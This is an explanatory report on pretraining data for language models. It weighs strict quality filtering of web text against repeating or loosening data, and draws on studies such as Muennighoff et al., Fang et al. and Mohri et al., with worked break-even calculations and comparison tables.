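Dolma 3 looks like an exception. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the model trained on it, describes cutting 252.6 billion web documents to 9.7 billion. The team searched for near-copies separately in each of 32 parts of the data, so copies in different parts could survive. That step removed 23% of the documents, whereas a similar step removed 66% in CuraWeb. The 8.1 trillion tokens therefore probably still contain many near-copies.

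Olmo 3's developers also replaced the single cutoff. They ranked pages by quality within each topic, dropped the worst and used the best up to seven times. In one example, they discard the bottom 40% and use the top 5% seven times. When they built a 250-billion-token training set from a trillion-token pool, this worked better than using each page in the top quarter once. The final training mix contained 4.5 trillion web tokens.

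In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that even basic cleaning rules can discard a lot of useful text. For example, a common rule filters out garbled pages by requiring most characters to be letters, but it also removes pages full of formulas. Standard rules would have kept 33% of the documents at that stage, while the team's relaxed version kept 87%. A later classifier removed about a third of what remained.

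The team, at the Chinese company Meituan, also compared five datasets by training 3-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens from each. CuraWeb averaged 48.1% over ten benchmarks, compared with 46.3% for DataComp-LM's set, 45.7% for Nemotron-CC, 45.3% for Dolma 3 and 44.3% for FineWeb-Edu. The larger datasets gain no advantage from their size in runs this short. When the team extended the comparison between CuraWeb and DataComp-LM's set to 1 trillion tokens, CuraWeb's lead stayed at about two points. Even 1 trillion tokens is only about as much distinct text as DataComp-LM's set contains.

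The paper argues that strict filters narrow the range of topics, but its figures support this mainly for FineWeb-Edu, where three topics account for 48% of the documents. DataComp-LM's dataset is about as varied as CuraWeb by the paper's measure.

The strictly filtered sets are still used to train smaller models. *OPEN-1B* (2026) used about 450 billion training tokens, roughly 80% of them web text from FineWeb-Edu and DataComp-LM's set. It did not remove the overlap between the two sets.

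NVIDIA has since expanded its dataset mainly with synthetic text. Its *Nemotron-Pre-Training-Dataset-v1 Release*, from August 2025, lists 3.4 trillion tokens of real English web text, even though it draws on eight more snapshots than the original. The release may have left out the lower quality levels, since NVIDIA trained only on medium quality and above. A further update in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) added over 2.5 trillion tokens, but 2.1 trillion were rewritten versions of existing pages, and only three snapshots were new. Better filters can't add pages the crawler missed. Paris and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that developers of open datasets compete over how to filter the same archive, and that its coverage limits all of their datasets.

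## Experiments in which good text runs short: strict filters against repetition

When a filter leaves too little text for a training run, a developer can repeat what remains or loosen the filter. The better choice depends on how quickly repeated text loses value. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, training more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, mainly on parts of C4. Up to about four epochs, repeated text was almost as good as fresh text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than one of the same size trained for one epoch on 178 billion.

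### How much a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would have the same training value as a repeated dataset:

D′ = U + U·R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant estimated at 15.4. The formula assumes that each repeat is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. Four epochs (R = 3) give D′ = 3.7U, or 93% of the value of 4U fresh tokens. The sixteenth epoch adds a little over a third as much as the first, and no amount of repetition can bring D′ above 16.4U.

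The constant R* is uncertain. The full formula also discounts parameters once a model is too large for its unique text. Without this second discount, R* is 2.9 and the formula fits the runs nearly as well, explaining 74% of the variation instead of 78%. This value and the one from the full formula are probably the source of the 3-to-15-fold range that Epoch took from the study. The team also left out runs in which extra epochs made the model worse, because the formula allows gains to level off but not to reverse.

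Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that about a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single epoch on the same text. They trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters and worked out how much fresh text would have given each one the same loss. Repeated tokens averaged half the value of fresh ones after four or five epochs at 20 tokens per parameter or fewer, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. Under the 2023 formula, that point comes at about 25 epochs. Some of the gap may arise because Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's weights toward zero during training and makes memorising harder.

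Larger models do best with fewer epochs when the amount of unique text is fixed. With 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the unique text grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed near 4 on web text.

### A worked example

DataComp-LM's strictly filtered set has 3.8 trillion tokens. According to the 2023 formula, ten epochs of it (R = 9) are worth about 30 trillion fresh tokens, and further repetition could raise that to at most about 62 trillion. One pass over a looser set ten times as large would use the same compute as the ten epochs and provide 38 trillion fresh tokens. The strict set therefore gives the better model if each of its tokens is worth at least 1.3 times as much as a token from the looser set.

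With more compute, the developer has to repeat the looser set too, but that set starts with far more left for the model to learn. The table shows how the break-even point rises.

| Training tokens | Strict set, effective tokens | Looser set, effective tokens | Break-even value of a strict token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 trillion | 30 trillion (10 epochs) | 38 trillion (1 epoch) | 1.3 |
| 76 trillion | 45 trillion (20 epochs) | 75 trillion (2 epochs) | 1.7 |
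| 152 trillion | 58 trillion (40 epochs) | 142 trillion (4 epochs) | 2.5 |
| 380 trillion | 62 trillion (100 epochs) | 297 trillion (10 epochs) | 4.8 |

With unlimited compute, the break-even value approaches 10, the ratio between the sizes of the two sets.

This calculation assumes that both sets lose value at the same rate and that repetition never does harm. If repeated tokens average half the value of fresh ones over ten epochs, as Chai and Xiong found at 300 tokens per parameter, the strict set yields 21 trillion effective tokens and the first break-even value rises to 1.8. The example also treats all 3.8 trillion tokens as distinct, but only about 1 trillion remain after removing near-copies. Ten epochs would amount to 38 passes over the distinct text, worth about 15 trillion fresh tokens. The looser set also contains copies, so the effect on the comparison is hard to calculate.

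The calculation also requires a single figure for how much better the strictly filtered text is, but that figure depends on the test. Training on FineWeb-Edu, for instance, improved models' MMLU scores but made them worse at predicting ordinary web pages.

### Repeating strictly filtered text

Muennighoff and colleagues ran an early test of filtering with a training budget of 84 billion tokens, starting from 178 billion tokens of C4. They kept the quarter of the text that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted best, and trained on it for almost two passes. This raised benchmark scores, in line with the theoretical advice to keep easy examples when data is scarce. They also tried strict deduplication, which left 21 billion tokens and required four passes, but it did not help. Filtering worked better on a noisier dataset, and they recommend reserving it for noisy data.

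Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) tested the first row of the worked example at a smaller scale in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*. They compared DataComp-LM's strict set, the 10% of RefinedWeb-style text that its classifier scores highest, with the full RefinedWeb-style text. Their largest model had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens. The table gives this model's CORE scores after training on the strict set, which the team shrank as the number of epochs rose.

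| Epochs on the strict set | Default weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

Training for ten epochs on the strictly filtered set beat training for one epoch on a superset ten times as large, provided the team raised the weight decay. Doubling the weight decay recovered more than half of the score lost to repetition. If the 2023 formula holds here, each strictly filtered token was worth at least 1.3 loosely filtered ones on these benchmarks. When models had more tokens per parameter, the strict set could be repeated more times before it lost its lead, which agrees with Chai and Xiong's measurements.

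If text becomes much scarcer than compute, however, Fang and colleagues expect that repeating the looser set a couple of times will probably beat repeating the strict set many times.

In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) found a larger advantage for strict filtering on German text. They filtered 496 million web documents with three classifiers, for coherence, information value and educational quality. The 5% of documents that passed all three contained 28 billion tokens. A model with 350 million parameters trained on these tokens for 3.6 epochs averaged 39.2% over six benchmarks, compared with 34.4% for one trained on 100 billion randomly sampled tokens. With 1 billion parameters, the lead was 5.1 points. Doubling the training to 7.2 epochs raised the larger model's score by 2.1 points, and the smaller model kept a clear lead over one trained on 200 billion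 randomly sampled tokens.

Filter quality mattered a great deal. Another group's filtered German set of 21 billion tokens scored 33.1% after 4.8 epochs, worse than random text. The full collection holds about 385 billion tokens, judging by the size of the random sample, so even the longer random-text baseline used only about half of it. The study shows that a small, well-chosen set can remain useful over seven epochs, but it doesn't test what happens once the random text runs out too.

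*Curió-Edu 7B* (2025) reports mixed results from further training existing models on Portuguese text. In one comparison, a model trained on 20 billion tokens of educational text scored higher than one trained on 100 billion unfiltered tokens. In another, the model trained on educational text scored 0.7 points higher than one trained on 20 billion unfiltered tokens, but about 0.7 points lower than one trained on all 100 billion.

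### Repeating the best text more often

Developers can also repeat good documents more often than mediocre ones, as the Olmo 3 team did. Fang and colleagues tried this with 7-billion-parameter models. In one test, they built a training set of 138 billion tokens from a pool of 280 billion, many of them duplicates. Using up to five copies of the best documents and fewer of weaker ones gave a score of 41.2 on CORE, compared with 40.4 for repeating each document in a narrower selection about three times. When they could choose from all 3.8 trillion tokens, one copy of each of the best documents did just as well.

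In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a formula that combines quality and repetition to look for the best data mixture. The team, mostly at ByteDance, ranked deduplicated English web text by quality and split it into six bands. In one pair of runs, a model trained on the top 5% about 16 times ended with a higher loss than one trained on it about 10 times and on more of the other text. They fitted the formula to 27 small runs, and it predicted the loss of models up to 7 billion parameters with an average error of 0.15%.

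Under the formula, a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained on as many tokens as the pool contained should take half its text from the top 5% and nearly all the rest from the next 15%. It would then make about ten passes over the best text and about three over the next band, and use almost none of the remaining 80%. This mixture beat the four others that Liu and colleagues tried. A fairly strict filter can therefore work better than looser ones even when there is enough compute to train on the whole pool once.

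### Looser filters for longer training

In experiments with more compute, the advantage of filtering reversed. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) studied models that learn to match images with captions. The full pool held 128 million pairs, and a popular filter kept the 10% whose captions best matched the images. After training on 128 million samples, which meant ten passes over the filtered set or one over the pool, the model trained on filtered data scored 7.5 percentage points higher on average across 18 tasks. After about 450 million samples, it scored lower than the model trained on the full pool. By then it had trained on each of its pairs about 35 times, compared with three or four times for the other model.

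Goyal and colleagues explain the reversal with a half-life. On fresh data, error falls in proportion to n^b, where n is the number of samples and b is a negative number that measures the data's usefulness. They assume b halves after a certain number of repetitions. For their best tenth of the data, b starts at −0.18, so doubling the samples cuts the removable part of the error by about 12%. After one half-life, the same doubling cuts it by only 6%. Less useful data that the model has not seen then becomes the better choice. In their experiments, after four epochs on the best tenth, another pass over it was less useful than a first pass over data ranked between the top 30% and 40%.

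The exact crossing point may not carry over to text. These models learn by comparing each image with many captions, so the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the dataset's size. A larger pool might therefore tolerate more repetition, and Goyal and colleagues note that the crossing point could come much later.

Two language-model studies from May 2026 found that including lower-quality text helped more as training compute grew. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) mixed a small pool of high-quality text with unlimited ordinary web text in models with 100 million parameters. When the pool was very small, enlarging it with a looser quality cutoff worked better than repeating its best slice, and after about 5 billion training tokens the best cutoff moved from the 95th to the 90th percentile. In *Introspective X Training* (2026), models trained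 only on the top quality tier got worse beyond about 10²¹ FLOP, while adding lower tiers, labeled by quality, helped more as compute grew.

### Training on unfiltered text

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, by Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, takes this trend to its limit. The Stanford team drew random samples of 0.67 to 10 billion tokens from DataComp-LM's unfiltered pool and trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on them. They varied the number of epochs and tuned weight decay to find the best model each dataset could produce, however much compute that took. Their main measure was the average loss on three other collections of text, including FineWeb-Edu.

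The experiments on the smallest pool compared five filters. Three each applied a single rule, removing text not in English, repetitive text, or text with too few common English words, and kept between 28% and 50% of the tokens. A RefinedWeb-style filter kept 13%, and DataComp-LM's full filter kept 2%. For models with 330 million parameters or more, training on unfiltered text eventually gave better results than training on the output of any of the five filters. For the smallest model, unfiltered text showed no sign of overtaking four of the filters, even after 100 billion training tokens.

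DataComp-LM's filter left only about 14 million tokens of the smallest pool, which is very little for a model with hundreds of millions of parameters. So the team also tested a filtered set of 100 million tokens, about seven times as many. Unfiltered text still gave better results when the models were large enough and trained for long enough.

To test how much bad text a model can tolerate, the team added documents from outside the pool and shuffled the words within each one. This hurt the 15-million-parameter model. But after about 11 billion training tokens, most of these additions had improved the 330-million-parameter model. Only the largest addition, eight times the size of the pool, had not helped by then. A shuffled document about France still places "France" near "Paris", so a model can learn that the words are related. The advantage disappeared when the model was predicting the first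 word of a document, where it cannot yet tell whether the text is shuffled.

Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can store what it learns from junk separately from what it learns from good text. They expect false statements that look like good text to do more harm than junk, but think these are rare. When they used a language model to check web pages related to exam questions in four subjects, pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one.

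The number of training tokens needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text grows faster than the pool. With 1 billion parameters, a model trained on unfiltered text overtook one trained on RefinedWeb-style text after about one epoch on the 0.67-billion-token pool, three on a 2-billion-token pool and ten on the 10-billion-token pool. From such crossing points, the team estimated that training on the full 240-trillion-token pool would outperform training on RefinedWeb-style text at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is 2,000 times their figure for the largest current runs, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030. Epoch expects runs using one twentieth of that 10³⁰ FLOP to exhaust the usable stock of text.

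This figure comes from two calculations that imply very different models at 10³⁰ FLOP. One assumes 600 training tokens per parameter, which gives about 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes through the pool. The other assumes four passes, which gives about 174 trillion parameters. The agreement between the two budgets is therefore weaker support than it first appears. The estimate also extends a trend from pools that differ in size by a factor of only 15 to a pool 24,000 times larger than the largest of them.

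Mohri and colleagues list several other limits. They tested only dense models, which use every parameter to process every token, while many large models use only some. They also left out synthetic data and changes to the mix of text during training. Their small samples contain far fewer duplicates than all of Common Crawl, and newer snapshots contain more AI-generated text. They still expect filtering to matter when compute is the main constraint. Nobody appears to have published a direct reply since the paper came out in May 2026.

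### How far the results conflict

Most of the disagreement disappears when the training budget is measured in passes through the looser text.

| Study | Comparison | Passes through the looser text | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aynetdinov and colleagues | Best 5% against random German text | About 0.25 to 0.5 | Strict |
| Fang and colleagues | Best 10% against its superset | 1 | Strict, with raised weight decay |
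| Liu and colleagues | Mostly the best 20% against broader mixtures | 1 | Strict |
| Goyal and colleagues | Best 10% against unfiltered image-text data | 1 | Strict |
| Goyal and colleagues | The same | More than about 3.5 | Unfiltered |
| Mohri and colleagues, 1 billion parameters | RefinedWeb-style text against unfiltered text | More than 1 to 10, depending on the pool | Unfiltered |

The four-epoch result from 2023 also fits this pattern. It came from comparing repeated text with fresh text of the same quality, so ten epochs of good text could still beat one epoch of worse text.

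The number of passes alone doesn't explain why unfiltered text outperformed filtered text so early on Mohri's smallest pool. There, a model with 1 billion parameters had less than one unique token per parameter, while Fang's largest model made a single pass over the looser set at 20 tokens per parameter. A very large model gets through a small filtered set quickly, and it also learns better from poor text. The studies also measured performance differently, with Fang and Aynetdinov using benchmarks, which tend to favour educational text, and Mohri relying mainly on loss. Mohri's benchmark results were noisier but showed roughly the same trends as loss.

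A RefinedWeb-style filter that keeps 13% of the 240-trillion-token pool would leave about 31 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's 2026 run of 33 trillion tokens would go through that text about once. At one pass, Fang's strictly filtered set still performed better.
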